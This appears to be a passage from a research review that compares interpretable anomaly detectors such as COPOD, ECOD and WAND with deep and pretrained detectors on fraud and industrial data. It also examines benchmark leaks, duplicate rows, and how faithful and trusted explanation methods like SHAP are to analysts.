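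Suppose a bank trains an anomaly detector on 1,000 payments, including 20 undetected frauds from one scheme. The frauds have nearly identical features and are larger than any honest payment. The detector scores each new payment by its distance to the five nearest training records. When another payment from the same scheme arrives, its five nearest records are earlier frauds almost identical to it, so it scores as very normal. If the bank had removed the frauds from the training data, the nearest records would be honest payments far from it, and it would score as anomalous.

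At most 21 of the 1,001 payments have an amount at least as large as the new one, so the amount contributes at least 3.86 to the new payment's COPOD score. No honest payment has a smaller right-tail share, so the new payment already stands out, although removing the frauds would raise the contribution to 6.89. Because COPOD counts ranks, a few bad records can't easily mislead it, so removing them helps little.

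Given these results, clean data would probably not have brought ECOD any closer to DIFFINT in the DIFFINT study. It might have helped nearest-neighbour search a great deal, but the study did not include that detector. In Bershtman and Cohen's clean-data results, nearest neighbours beat TCCM by 0.043, so being the best of four neural networks is a limited achievement.

Nearest-neighbour search is also easier to read than a deep network. Its score is the average distance to the most similar training records, which an investigator can look up. If a flagged payment had a fee of 2 euros and the five most similar payments all had fees of about 20 euros, the investigator can see why it was flagged. With one neighbour and straight-line distance, the squared score is the sum of the squared differences for each feature.

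An explanation that compares a record with similar normal ones can wrongly implicate healthy features when one value is faulty, as an autoencoder's residuals can. With hundreds of features, few people could say why two records are close. But a team with a modest table of verified normal records can get explanations by example and nearly the highest accuracy available.

### When the average hides the cost

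These averages combine tables where checking each feature separately is enough to find the anomalies with tables where it is not. Diop separated the two cases using artificial data with 50 to 200 strongly correlated features. Some anomalies broke the correlations among three or six features while each value stayed close to normal. On these, ECOD's ROC-AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing, while WAND's was 0.91. WAND's score is still partly readable, so the loss comes from treating features as independent. A team can avoid that without choosing a deep detector.

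In another experiment, Diop drew normal records from distributions with many extreme values and created anomalies by shifting single features. In one setting, WAND had a ROC-AUC of 0.94, Isolation Forest 0.86 and ECOD 0.75, although the anomalies did not depend on combinations of features. ECOD probably scored lowest because it uses only ranks, so the largest payment in a dataset gets the same tail share whether it exceeds the second largest by one euro or by a million. This matters for a bank because payment amounts often include a few very large values.

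### Models pretrained on many tables

Older deep detectors start from nothing on each new table. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, learn from many other tables first.

Bershtman and Cohen build on TabPFN, as uLEAD-TabPFN does. Their simpler method, ZEN, leaves the network unchanged:

1. It passes every record through TabPFN and takes the network's internal numbers for it.
2. It repeats this with random halves of the features and with all of them.
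3. It measures how far each training record lies from its own neighbours and gives isolated ones a lower trust weight.
4. It scores a new record by its average distance to its nearest neighbours among these internal numbers, after dividing each distance by the neighbour's trust weight.

The weights averaged 0.70 for hidden anomalies and 1.16 for normal records. A distance of 1 to a typical hidden anomaly therefore counts as 1.43, and the same distance to a typical normal record counts as 0.86, so a new fraud close to an old one no longer looks so normal. FOCUS adds a short round of training that pulls the trusted records closer together.

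With contaminated training data, FOCUS was significantly better than every other detector in the comparison, and it led COPOD by 0.056. Pretraining alone does not explain this lead, because plain nearest-neighbour search on TabPFN's internal numbers scored 0.741, slightly below COPOD. Adding artificial records to the examples that TabPFN receives raised the score by 0.009, the feature subsets raised it by another 0.019, and the trust weights by another 0.028. The largest improvement came from the trust weights, which handle contamination, and in principle a team could also apply them to distances between the original features.

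Polewczyk and colleagues found a smaller gap. With contaminated training data, mean ROC-AUC was 0.738 for FlexTab, which was trained on about 300,000 real tables, 0.749 for TACTIC, which was pretrained specifically for anomaly detection, and 0.712 for ECOD. They concluded that virtually all current methods were statistically indistinguishable in this setting, as Han and colleagues had in 2022. FlexTab's training tables had a small overlap with the test datasets, which could favour FlexTab slightly.

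When trained on clean data, FOCUS and FlexTab beat COPOD or ECOD by about 0.11, but FOCUS beat nearest neighbours by only 0.008 and FlexTab by only 0.006. Nearest neighbours had the better mean rank in both studies.

The pretrained models also need more computation. Bershtman and Cohen's method handles 3,500 records a minute on a powerful graphics processor, so a million payments would take almost five hours. They tested it on reference sets of no more than 10,000 records, while ECOD has no such limit in practice.

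### Larger benchmarks

ADBench is small enough that a new method can overfit it, and researchers usually report on it when their own method does well. TCCM came first in its developers' study, third of four in Diop and Plantevit's comparison, and well behind nearest neighbours in Bershtman and Cohen's. Results for detectors the researchers weren't promoting therefore deserve more weight than the winning method's margin.

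In *From Zero to Hero*, Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained detectors only on inliers and tested them on more than 1,500 datasets. They added two collections to ADBench. OddBench has 690 real tables whose descriptions mark some records with terms such as "fraud", "failure" or "defect". OvRBench has 756 datasets made from classification problems, with one class as normal and a sample of the others as anomalies. An anomaly in OvRBench may just belong to another ordinary category, so OddBench is closer to what a bank needs.

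Their own model, OutFormer, learned from artificial tables with labelled anomalies, some with extreme values and others that only broke the dependence between features. The table gives mean ranks among twelve detectors, ordered by ROC-AUC.

| Detector | ADBench | All datasets |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | 4.02 | 5.06 |
| TabPFN, predicting each feature from the others | 4.74 | 5.39 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.05 | 5.41 |
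| Isolation Forest | 8.46 | 6.57 |
| Deep SVDD | 9.81 | 6.34 |

OutFormer's ROC-AUC was significantly better than Isolation Forest's on the full collection, but not significantly better than that of nearest neighbours. It beat nearest neighbours on 45% of the datasets, tied on 14% and lost on 41%. When Ding and colleagues used average precision instead, OutFormer was significantly better than all the other methods. Average precision gives more weight to the top-ranked alerts, so a team that can check only a few could benefit from choosing OutFormer over nearest neighbours despite their similar ROC-AUC results.

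Detector rankings depend on the benchmark. Deep SVDD ranked last of the twelve detectors on ADBench but above Isolation Forest on the full collection. ADBench is an unrepresentative sample, so its results alone don't justify rejecting deep detectors.

TabPFN's anomaly score in this comparison is the average of its prediction errors, one for each feature, so it can be read in the same limited way as an autoencoder's residuals.

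Ding and colleagues' main comparison leaves out COPOD and ECOD, but Deng (2026), in *When Identical Rows Disagree*, ran both on all 690 datasets in OddBench, which is part of the 2,446-dataset MacrOData collection. With inlier-only training, the mean ROC-AUC was 0.712 for Isolation Forest, 0.673 for HBOS, 0.665 for ECOD and 0.654 for COPOD. COPOD trailed Isolation Forest by 0.058, close to the 0.051 that Bershtman and Cohen found on ADBench. All four scores are lower than on ADBench, so real faults and frauds seem to be harder to find than ADBench's anomalies. Since pretrained models and nearest neighbours outrank Isolation Forest on MacrOData, COPOD and ECOD probably trail them there by more than they trail Isolation Forest.

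### Duplicated and contradictory records

Bershtman and Cohen found a data leak in ADBench's official software. The software enlarges the twelve tables that have fewer than 1,000 records by duplicating records before it splits the data into training and test sets. Most test records in those tables therefore have an exact copy in the training data.

When the training data contains only normal records, duplicates shared with the test set make normal test records look more normal than they should, which favours methods that memorise the training data. When the training data also contains anomalies, a test anomaly may have an exact copy there, which can cause it to be missed. COPOD is less sensitive to duplicates because copying all records equally leaves the share of records in each tail almost unchanged. Bershtman and Cohen used the twelve tables at their original size, so their figures avoid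 this leak, but older results from the unchanged software may not.

OddBench has its own problems. Deng looked for exactly identical rows and found:

- the same row in the training and test data of 355 of the 690 datasets
- identical rows with conflicting labels in 147 datasets
- a test anomaly identical to a normal training record in 137 datasets

Identical rows may be correct, since two customers can make the same payment, or the published table may lack the column that distinguished a fraud from an honest purchase. But no detector can separate them, so conflicting labels limit the highest possible ROC-AUC. Suppose a test set has 10 frauds and 90 honest payments, and 4 of the frauds are identical to 6 of the honest payments. The best possible detector ranks the other 6 frauds first and the mixed group second. It gets half credit for the 24 fraud-honest pairs within that group, so its ROC-AUC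 is 888/900, or 0.987. In OddBench, the highest possible ROC-AUC is below 0.95 for 17 datasets and below 0.90 for seven of them.

Repeated rows also give some records more influence over the result. Deng recalculated the scores of Isolation Forest, HBOS, ECOD and COPOD, counting each combination of features and label once. Depending on the detector, ROC-AUC changed by at least 0.05 on 50 to 61 datasets, and a different detector scored best on 30. The average scores fell by about 0.01 or less, and the detectors' ranking by average score stayed the same. COPOD and ECOD therefore still do worse on average, but a result on a single dataset can easily depend on how duplicates are counted.

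### A few labelled anomalies

Banks often have some confirmed frauds. The widely used card-fraud dataset has 492 frauds among 284,807 payments, so labelling 1% of the anomalies means confirming about five frauds.

Even a few labels can help a great deal. In Polewczyk and colleagues' tests, a version of FlexTab for anomaly detection reached a mean ROC-AUC of 0.836 with 1% of the anomalies labelled, compared with 0.738 without labels. ECOD, which cannot use labels, reached 0.712. With 5% labelled, TabICL, another pretrained model, reached 0.880. A detector can learn from labels which unusual payments matter to the bank, while ECOD treats a rare holiday purchase and a rare fraud in the same way.

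The method also has to use the labels well. Han and colleagues reported in 2022 that most methods given 1% of the labels could beat the best method without any. But in the newer tests, three of the four older specialised detectors scored between 0.679 and 0.725 with 1% labelled, below the 0.729 that Isolation Forest reached with no labels.

*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined this question using WSADBench, a benchmark with 36 methods and 61 datasets. The table compares the mean average precision on tabular data of the best detector designed for scarce labels with that of CatBoost, a general classifier that combines many decision trees.

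| Share of anomalies labelled | Best specialised detector | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.555 | 0.521 |
| 10% | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| 50% | 0.816 | 0.842 |
| 100% | 0.864 | 0.883 |

Specialised deep detectors lead only when labels are extremely scarce. With 10% of the anomalies labelled, an ordinary classifier is already ahead.

Neither benchmark shows how much of the gap is due to readability, because both compare complex methods that use labels with readable detectors, such as ECOD, that use none. Readable detectors can also learn from labels, as DIAD did from five labelled anomalies. With enough labels, fraud detection becomes an ordinary prediction problem, and Rudin argues that readable models are often just as accurate on such problems. A fair test would train an additive model and CatBoost on the same labels.

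Labels cover only known frauds. Han and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on these labels can miss new types of anomaly. This is a reason to keep a detector that needs no labels, even if its average score is lower.

### Images and time series

The image benchmarks for tabular detectors use numbers from a pretrained network instead of pixels. COPOD can score such data, but the terms of its score then refer to numbers an inspector can't interpret. Diop and Plantevit left these datasets out of the DIFFINT study for this reason. On such data, a team using COPOD would give up accuracy without getting a readable explanation.

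Deep methods also keep their advantage for longer on images as more anomalies are labelled. In WSADBench, with 1% of the anomalies labelled, the best specialised detector had an average precision of 0.520, compared with 0.448 for CatBoost. With 10% labelled, the scores were 0.694 and 0.635. With all anomalies labelled, a specialised network still led, 0.826 to 0.802.

A readable image detector needs named features. In Diop's test on birds, WAND separated the sparrows from the other birds perfectly when it used named attributes, and had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 when it used numbers from a pretrained network. The readable features did not reduce accuracy, but the task was easy. A factory would first have to measure meaningful attributes of each product, and small scratches may not show up in any of them.

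These benchmarks don't show how much accuracy readable detectors lose on time series. Han and colleagues treat time series as a different problem, and Bouman and colleagues exclude them because they are hard to compare with tables in one study. WSADBench includes surveillance video but no sensor readings over time. It isn't safe to apply the tabular results to time series, because an anomaly may lie only in the order of the values. A temperature of 20 degrees can be normal at noon and alarming at midnight, and a sensor stuck at 20 degrees produces readings that each look ordinary. An engineer can add features such as the time of day and the change since the last reading, then run ECOD on the result, but its accuracy will depend on whether those features capture the fault.

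### The gap by condition

The gaps below are differences in mean ROC-AUC.

| Condition | Cost of the readable detector | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tables, contaminated training, compared with older deep detectors | None on average for COPOD and ECOD | Fairly strong, though the studies share most of their datasets |
| Tables, contaminated training, compared with pretrained models | About 0.04 to 0.06 for COPOD and ECOD | Mixed: significant in one study but not in another |
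| Tables, clean training, COPOD or ECOD | About 0.11 compared with the best pretrained models | Strong on ADBench, with indirect support from OddBench |
| Tables, clean training, nearest neighbours | Less than 0.01 | Strong for ROC-AUC, but OutFormer leads in average precision |
| Anomalies visible only in combinations of features | Up to 0.38 for ECOD, but WAND avoids most of it | Artificial data, supported by how ECOD works |
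| Tables with 1% of anomalies labelled | About 0.12 for ECOD, which ignores the labels | Good for the value of labels, weak for the cost of readability |
| Images | Unknown | One easy example with named attributes |
| Time series | Unknown | No direct comparison in these benchmarks |

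## How well explanations match the detector and the anomaly

Giving up some accuracy for an interpretable detector makes sense only if its explanations are better than those that SHAP or a similar method can produce for a more accurate detector. A good explanation is both faithful and plausible. Researchers use five main tests, none of which covers both.

| Test | What a good result shows | How a poor explanation can still do well |
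|---|---|---|
| Plant anomalies with known faulty features, and check whether the explanation ranks those features first | The explanation finds the fault | It may ignore the detector and pick the most extreme values |
| Replace the top-ranked features with normal values, and watch the score | The score depends on those features | The replacement values may happen to suit the explanation method |
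| Compare the rankings from two methods | Both methods respond to something they have in common | Both may make the same mistake |
| Retrain the detector and explain it again | The explanation does not depend on chance events in training | A method that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable |
| Randomise the detector's weights and explain it again | The explanation depends on what the detector learned | An explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong |

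In the example of the thief who bought four phones, an explanation that names the terminal's software version fails a test based on known faults, but it passes a replacement test because changing the version lowers the score.

### Planted faults

Diop tested explanations of WAND on the artificial data in which some anomalies broke the correlations between features and others shifted three or six features individually. The table gives the probability that a faulty feature gets a larger share than a healthy one, which is ROC-AUC applied to features instead of records.

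| Explanation | Detector explained | Shifted features | Broken correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAND's gradients | WAND | 0.993 | 0.680 |
| WAND's percentages | WAND | 0.977 | 0.660 |
| ECOD's terms | ECOD | 0.968 | 0.635 |
| SHAP | WAND | 0.887 | 0.632 |
| LIME | WAND | 0.585 | 0.504 |
| Weighted path counts | Isolation Forest | 0.498 | 0.499 |

With 100 features, three of them faulty, a value of 0.993 means that on average fewer than one healthy feature outranks each faulty one. A value of 0.887 means that about 11 do, and 0.680 means about 31. For shifted features, the explanations that come with WAND and ECOD are therefore much more useful than SHAP's explanations of WAND. SHAP also needed about 9,700 extra scores and 230 milliseconds per explanation, while WAND and ECOD needed no extra scores.

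For broken correlations, none of the explanations would help an investigator much. Diop stresses that WAND still leads, and that ECOD's explanations are irrelevant because ECOD cannot detect these anomalies. But WAND detects them well and still ranks their faulty features poorly, so good detection doesn't guarantee a good explanation, even when both come from the same calculation. One likely reason for the poor ranking is that both of WAND's formulas multiply a feature's share by its distance from the median, which is small when each value looks normal.

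### Replacing the top-ranked features

Planted faults don't show whether an explanation describes the detector. To test this, Diop used 33 real datasets from ADBench and the following procedure:

1. Replace the features of a flagged record with their medians, starting with the highest-ranked, and record how fast the score falls.
2. Start with every feature at its median, restore the original values in the same order, and record how fast the score rises.
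3. Divide both curves by the record's original score, and subtract the area under the falling curve from the area under the rising one.

The result lies between −1 and 1, and random rankings average about 0. WAND's percentages averaged 0.63 and its gradients 0.60. SHAP and LIME, again used to explain WAND, averaged 0.52 and 0.34. ECOD's terms and Isolation Forest's path counts, again used to explain their own detectors, averaged 0.29 and 0.03.

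ECOD's low figure does not support Diop's conclusion that its explanations do not carry over to real anomalies. In PyOD's ECOD, replacing a continuous feature with its median lowers the score by that feature's term minus 0.69, the lowest value a term can take. Ranking features by their terms therefore makes the score fall and rise as fast as possible, so no other explanation of ECOD could do better on data with continuous features.

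ECOD's result is low because its score is spread over many features. Suppose a payment has ten features, where one extreme value adds 6.21 to the score and nine ordinary ones add an average of 1.69 each, for a total of 21.4. Replacing the extreme value lowers the score by only 5.5, about a quarter, and replacing all ten values still leaves 6.9. WAND subtracts a baseline from each distance, so ordinary features add little to its score. The difference between the two results therefore reflects how the detectors compute their scores more than how good their explanations are.

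The comparison between WAND's percentages and SHAP is fairer, because both explain WAND. WAND's percentages did at least as well as SHAP on 85% of the datasets. However, both the test and the percentages use the median as their reference point. When a very large payment has a median fee, WAND's percentages never attribute the anomaly to the fee. The test cannot detect this, because replacing the fee with its median changes nothing. Diop did not try other replacement values.

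### Tests that favour one method

A replacement test can favour one method even more strongly. To compare six explanation methods for standard and masked autoencoders, Elrashid and colleagues used recordings of an industrial wood planer. They replaced the highlighted moments of a recording with the autoencoder's own reproduction of them, and measured faithfulness as

Faithfulness = max(0, 1 − error after replacement / error before replacement)

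One of the six methods was the error map, which highlights the moments that the autoencoder reproduced worst. Replacing those moments with the reproduction removes the largest errors, so the error map has a built-in advantage. It was the most faithful method for the masked autoencoder when only the most prominent moments counted. This advantage affects the comparison between the two autoencoders less, because the masked one had more faithful explanations with all six methods.

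One version of the test replaced only segments that overlapped with faults marked by people, which mixes faithfulness with plausibility. If the detector responded to noise that nobody had marked, an explanation that correctly highlighted the noise got no credit.

Elrashid and colleagues also tested plausibility separately, by comparing the peaks of each explanation with the times when the fault was audible. Expert annotators had marked these times in 46 of the 105 anomalous test recordings. The comparison used the F-score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. The best F-score was 0.63 for the masked autoencoder, with a map of plain gradients, and 0.55 for the standard autoencoder, with the error map.

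These are the highest values across six methods and a range of thresholds, so a factory choosing a method and threshold in advance should expect lower ones. The annotators also left out recordings in which the fault was hard to hear. The masked autoencoder gave better explanations, possibly with no loss of accuracy. Its mean ROC-AUC over five training runs was 0.864, against 0.885 for the standard autoencoder, but results varied between runs by more than that difference.

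An earlier industrial study has a similar weakness. In 2024, Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues, in *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, simulated a mill that rolls steel strip to a target thickness. They generated 20,000 records with 42 variables, 3% of them anomalous, and trained eight detectors. An autoencoder was the most accurate, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for Isolation Forest. They explained the detectors with SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations, and judged the results by four measures:

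- faithfulness, the correlation between the total share of a random set of features and the fall in the score when those features are replaced
- stability, based on the largest change in the explanation, relative to the change in the record, among similar records
- compactness, which is better when a few features hold most of the total share
- computing time.

SHAP scored best on these measures. But KernelSHAP fits its shares so that their sums predict the scores of partly replaced records, which is nearly what this faithfulness measure checks. Jakubowski and colleagues simulated the faults, such as increased friction and worn bearings, so they knew the cause of every anomaly, but none of their four measures compares the explanations with those causes.

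### Why agreement is weak evidence

WAND's percentages and gradients have an average rank correlation of 0.80. (A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones.) Diop treats this as a sign of consistency, but some of the agreement would occur even if both methods were wrong, because both formulas multiply by the distance from the median.

Diop and Plantevit relied more heavily on agreement with other methods to test DIFFINT's label-free importance (LFI), a single ranking of intervals for all records. They created artificial data with 20 to 36 features, of which 6 to 14 varied within narrow limits, and made anomalies by violating those limits. They compared LFI's ranking of features with rankings from other methods, averaged over many flagged anomalies.

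| Ranking | Correlation with LFI | Stability over retraining | Passes through the network per anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFI | – | 0.71 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.66 | 24 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.72 | 0.67 | 120 |
| ECOD's tail terms | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0 |

Diop and Plantevit conclude that LFI provides the same global information as KernelSHAP without extra computation. But LFI agrees most closely with ECOD's terms, which are computed from the data alone, without DIFFINT's network. A method can therefore agree with LFI without explaining the detector.

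A correlation of 0.7 is also no evidence that the methods agree on the order of the features as well as on which ones belong in the top group. Every ranking in the table put all the relevant features ahead of all the others, and that alone can produce a correlation this high. For example, if 10 of 28 features are relevant, two rankings that put those ten first but order the features at random within each group have an average correlation of 0.69.

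The perfect separation was also to be expected, because LFI ranks features with narrow intervals first and the anomalies all violated narrow limits. LFI does not use the anomalies, so it would have ranked those features first even if the anomalies had affected the other features.

Randomising the model gave better evidence. When Diop and Plantevit replaced DIFFINT's learned weights with random ones, the new LFI ranking had a correlation of only 0.01 with the original, so LFI depends on what the network learned. They did not report this check for the other methods, although it would have been most informative for ECOD's terms, which randomising the network cannot change.

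LFI was also fairly stable on real data. Over five training runs with different data splits, the average correlation between rankings was 0.74 on Glass, 0.88 on Ionosphere and 0.92 on Cardio.

### TCCM's own explanations compared with SHAP

*Evaluating the Intrinsic Interpretability of Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching* (Szekeres-Kovács, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, compares a deep detector's own explanations with post-hoc ones for the same model. The detector is TCCM, whose own explanation is the size of the network's error on each feature. The four datasets contain descriptions of celebrities' faces (with baldness as the anomaly), measurements of forest land, simulated gamma-ray observations, and network traffic with attacks.

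1. Train TCCM on half of the normal records.
2. Select the test records with the highest scores, as many as there are true anomalies.
3. Calculate each feature's share for every selected record, once from TCCM's errors and once with KernelSHAP applied to TCCM's score.
4. Average the shares over the records, and rank the features by their averages.
5. Compare the top ten features of the two rankings.

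The main measure of agreement is rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top places:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ_d p^(d−1) · A_d

Here A_d is the proportion of features that the two top-d lists share, and p is 0.9. On the same TCCM model, the overlap ranged from 0.08 to 0.43. In the thesis, values from 0.2 to 0.5 count as moderate agreement and values above 0.5 as strong.

These labels are misleading because the sum stops at d = 10, so even identical rankings score only 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. The chance level also varies with the number of features. Random rankings average 0.30 with 10 features, 0.08 with 39 and 0.01 with 290. The last four columns below rescale the overlap so that 0 is the chance level and 1 means identical rankings.

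| Dataset | Features | Overlap with SHAP on TCCM | Rescaled: SHAP on TCCM | SHAP on DTE | Decision tree | Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 39 | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Forest | 10 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.41 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| Gamma rays | 10 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| Network traffic | 290 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

On three datasets, the agreement between TCCM's and SHAP's explanations of the same model is about a third of the way from chance to perfect. On the face dataset, they agree no better than chance. The thesis also reports a significant rank correlation of −0.62 for the face dataset and presents it as a sign that one method ranks low the features that the other ranks high. But the calculation gives rank 11 to every feature missing from a method's top ten, so two top-ten lists with no features in common get a correlation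 of about −0.86 even if the full rankings are unrelated.

### What the disagreement means

The two explanations can have low agreement without either being wrong, because they measure different things. TCCM's errors show where the network's output missed its target, while SHAP shows which inputs raised the score compared with normal background records. In the example of the stuck thermometer in the warm tank, both calculations are exact, but the residuals attributed the anomaly mostly to the stuck thermometer, and Shapley values computed from the average record attributed it only to the other two.

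Averaging over records can hide disagreement as well as create it. Suppose half of a bank's anomalous payments have an incorrect amount and the other half an incorrect fee. If one method always names the right feature and another always names the other one, they disagree about every payment but give amount and fee the same average shares. The thesis does not report how often its two methods agree on single payments, which are what an investigator deals with.

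Some of the disagreement may also be sampling error. The recommended number of feature sets for KernelSHAP on the network traffic is 2,628. Szekeres-Kovács used 500 to explain TCCM and 50 to explain DTE, a slower detector. Fifty feature sets give 50 equations, which are too few to determine 290 unknown shares without further assumptions.

On network traffic, TCCM's own explanations agreed much better with SHAP's explanations of DTE than with SHAP's explanations of TCCM. If agreement with SHAP measured how well an explanation describes TCCM, the opposite should have happened. The DTE comparison used only 100 records per dataset, so the choice of records may explain some of the difference.

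Szekeres-Kovács then compared TCCM with two simpler models, Isolation Forest and a decision tree, using 70% of each dataset for training. TCCM and Isolation Forest trained only on the normal records in that 70%, while the decision tree also trained on labelled anomalies.

| ROC-AUC | TCCM, first experiment | TCCM, new split | Decision tree | Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.645 | 0.752 | 0.909 | 0.729 |
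| Forest | 0.977 | 0.923 | 0.998 | 0.816 |
| Gamma rays | 0.808 | 0.513 | 0.858 | 0.779 |
| Network traffic | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.959 |

The tree was the most accurate on every dataset, but it had the advantage of labels. The thesis concludes that TCCM consistently outperformed Isolation Forest, although TCCM did clearly worse on the gamma-ray data. Szekeres-Kovács suggests that the new split may explain part of TCCM's fall to 0.513. The fall is surprisingly large for a change of split, so the figure is weak evidence for or against TCCM.

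TCCM's feature rankings hardly agreed with those of the two simpler models, but this is little evidence about readable explanations. The thesis ranked the simpler models' features by permutation importance, which is how much shuffling a feature's values lowers ROC-AUC. This measures how well a feature separates labelled anomalies from normal records overall. The tree has at most four levels, so a user could explain any alert by reading up to four conditions, but the thesis does not test those explanations.

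TCCM's own explanations also changed between training runs, and these changes did not track changes in accuracy. On network traffic, the ten top-ranked features in the first experiment and in the new split had only one feature in common, although the ROC-AUC was almost the same. On the forest data, elevation fell from first place to seventh. On the gamma rays, the top three features stayed the same, although the detector had dropped from useful to barely better than guessing.

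Szekeres-Kovács recommends TCCM's own explanations when the detector is accurate, and additional post-hoc explanations when it is not. The experiments do not test this advice, because they include neither known faulty features nor a replacement test. The thesis notes that arched eyebrows and a blurry picture, two of TCCM's top features for the faces, are strange reasons for baldness. But TCCM's ROC-AUC was 0.645, so many of the explained records probably showed people who were not bald, and TCCM could really have flagged them for their eyebrows.

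### Explaining when and explaining which feature

In time series, an explanation can also show when the anomaly occurred. Denzel, Stadelmann and colleagues (2026) studied the Anomaly Transformer in *Intrinsic and Post-Hoc Explainability for Anomaly Detection in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. This network learns how strongly each moment in a sequence relates to every other. Normal moments tend to have links across the whole sequence, while anomalous ones relate mostly to their neighbours. A moment's anomaly score is its reconstruction error multiplied by a weight that is larger when its links are more local.

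An analyst can inspect these links directly, since they are part of the score. Denzel and colleagues compared them with a version of KernelSHAP that replaces whole blocks of time or whole features with normal traffic. The links accurately showed when attacks occurred, while KernelSHAP highlighted different features than the network's attention did. They conclude that the two kinds of explanation complement each other and that analysts need both.

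The conclusion about time is easier to check than the one about features, because the dataset's labels show when attacks took place but not which of the 114 features each attack disturbed. The two methods may therefore be complementary, or one may be wrong about the features. One reason to doubt the attention-based feature explanation is that it multiplies the attention weights by the input values and leaves out the reconstruction error, which is half of the score's formula, so its numbers are not shares of the score.

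### Comparisons that are still missing

These studies leave open the comparison that matters most to a team choosing between a readable detector and a deep one with SHAP.

| Comparison | Evidence in these studies |
|---|---|
| WAND's own explanations and SHAP on WAND | Planted faults and replacement tests |
| TCCM's own explanations and SHAP on TCCM | Agreement between average rankings only |
| DIFFINT's LFI and SHAP on DIFFINT | Agreement and planted faults, for whole-detector rankings only |
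| Error maps and gradient methods on autoencoders | Times marked by people and replacement tests, for one industrial machine |
| ECOD's terms and SHAP on WAND | Planted faults, with different detectors explained |
| ECOD's terms and SHAP on a deep detector | None |
| COPOD's terms and any other explanation | None |

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train COPOD, ECOD and an autoencoder on the same normal records, then plant faults in single features and in the relations between features. For each anomaly, they would record whether the detector raised an alert and whether the explanation named a faulty feature. They would need to count only the cases where both happened, because an investigator wouldn't see the explanation of an anomaly that raised no alert. For example, ECOD's terms ranked faulty features better than chance even for Diop's broken correlations, which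 ECOD could hardly detect.

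## What makes an explained alert trustworthy

People trust an alert when they rely on it, and the alert is trustworthy when they are right to do so. An explanation can raise trust without improving trustworthiness. Suppose a bank's detector produces 100 alerts, 30 of them about real fraud. If the explanations persuade investigators to block all 100 cards, the investigators trust every alert, but 70 honest customers can't use their cards. Better explanations would help investigators identify the 30 alerts about real fraud.

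### Studies that asked for opinions

*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg et al.) also reports a study with experts at a large car manufacturer that wanted to find fraud and human error in warranty claims. An autoencoder scored 15,000 claims with 1,000 features each. The experts received the 114 most anomalous claims, with tables of the features that contributed to or offset each anomaly, and decided which needed further inspection.

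In interviews afterwards, four of the experts said the tables showed them where to start. They needed a day to get used to the tables and found them more helpful for complicated claims than easy ones. Antwarg and colleagues also report that the top one to three features explained the anomaly in over 85% of the claims.

The study used a real task and real claims, but it reports no comparison with experts who received the same claims without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations led to better decisions. The 85% figure is also hard to interpret because nobody knew the true cause of each anomaly.

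Several recent security studies offer limited evidence that their explanations help analysts. *PROVEX* (2025) explains alerts about chains of events on a computer. In its example, a web server starts a command shell, which then reads a sensitive file, and the explanation highlights the server starting the shell. The evidence that this helps analysts comes from the researchers' own assessment and feedback from peers.

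*AnomalyExplainer Explainable AI for LLM-based anomaly detection using BERTViz and Captum* (2025) asked 13 people to try a chatbot that explains anomalies in system logs. Ten found it easy or very easy to use. Seven somewhat trusted its predictions, and one trusted them fully. Whether that level of trust was appropriate depends on how often the predictions were right, which these answers don't measure.

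Tripathi's *Attributable Decomposition of Deep Learning Anomaly Detection in Financial Statements* cites similar evidence from auditing, where a user study by Gnoss and colleagues confirmed the usability of SHAP explanations. However, those explanations described surrogate models trained on labelled data, so they did not directly explain an anomaly detector.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports that novices trusted plain-language explanations too much, while professionals preferred structured or editable ones. Tools that let analysts change a value and see the effect encouraged them to reason for themselves. The paper recommends plain-language explanations as the main type for junior analysts, with the interactive view only as a second step, although its own finding suggests the opposite order.

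### Studies that measured decisions

*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared whether people found an explanation helpful with whether they judged the image correctly. In an online study, 32 participants gave 582 responses to product images, each assessed by one of three systems. They said whether they agreed with the system's verdict and whether its explanation was helpful. The researchers counted an explanation as misleading if a participant found it helpful but reached the wrong conclusion.

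CONVAD computes its verdict from scores for named concepts, so its explanation is part of the calculation. AnomalyGPT and Anomaly-OV use language models to put their explanations into words. CONVAD's explanations were misleading in 3.1% of responses, compared with 11.7% for AnomalyGPT and 18.4% for Anomaly-OV. Participants found Anomaly-OV's explanations slightly more helpful than CONVAD's, so choosing between the two on helpfulness alone would have favored Anomaly-OV despite its higher rate of misleading explanations.

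The study supports readable detectors, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because each system made its own predictions and one that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to mislead people. A fairer test would show people the same verdicts with different explanations.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) came closer to this by testing three professional fraud analysts on 1,300 real transactions. The analysts saw either the transaction data alone, the data with a model's fraud score, or both with an explanation from a method such as LIME or SHAP. The study measured their accuracy, false alarms, missed frauds and decision times.

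The analysts were slowest but most accurate when they saw only the data. Adding the score made them less accurate, and adding an explanation recovered part of the lost accuracy. Comparing only scores with and without explanations would have made explanations look helpful, even though the analysts did better with neither. All the transactions came from the range where the model was uncertain, which is where its score is least useful.

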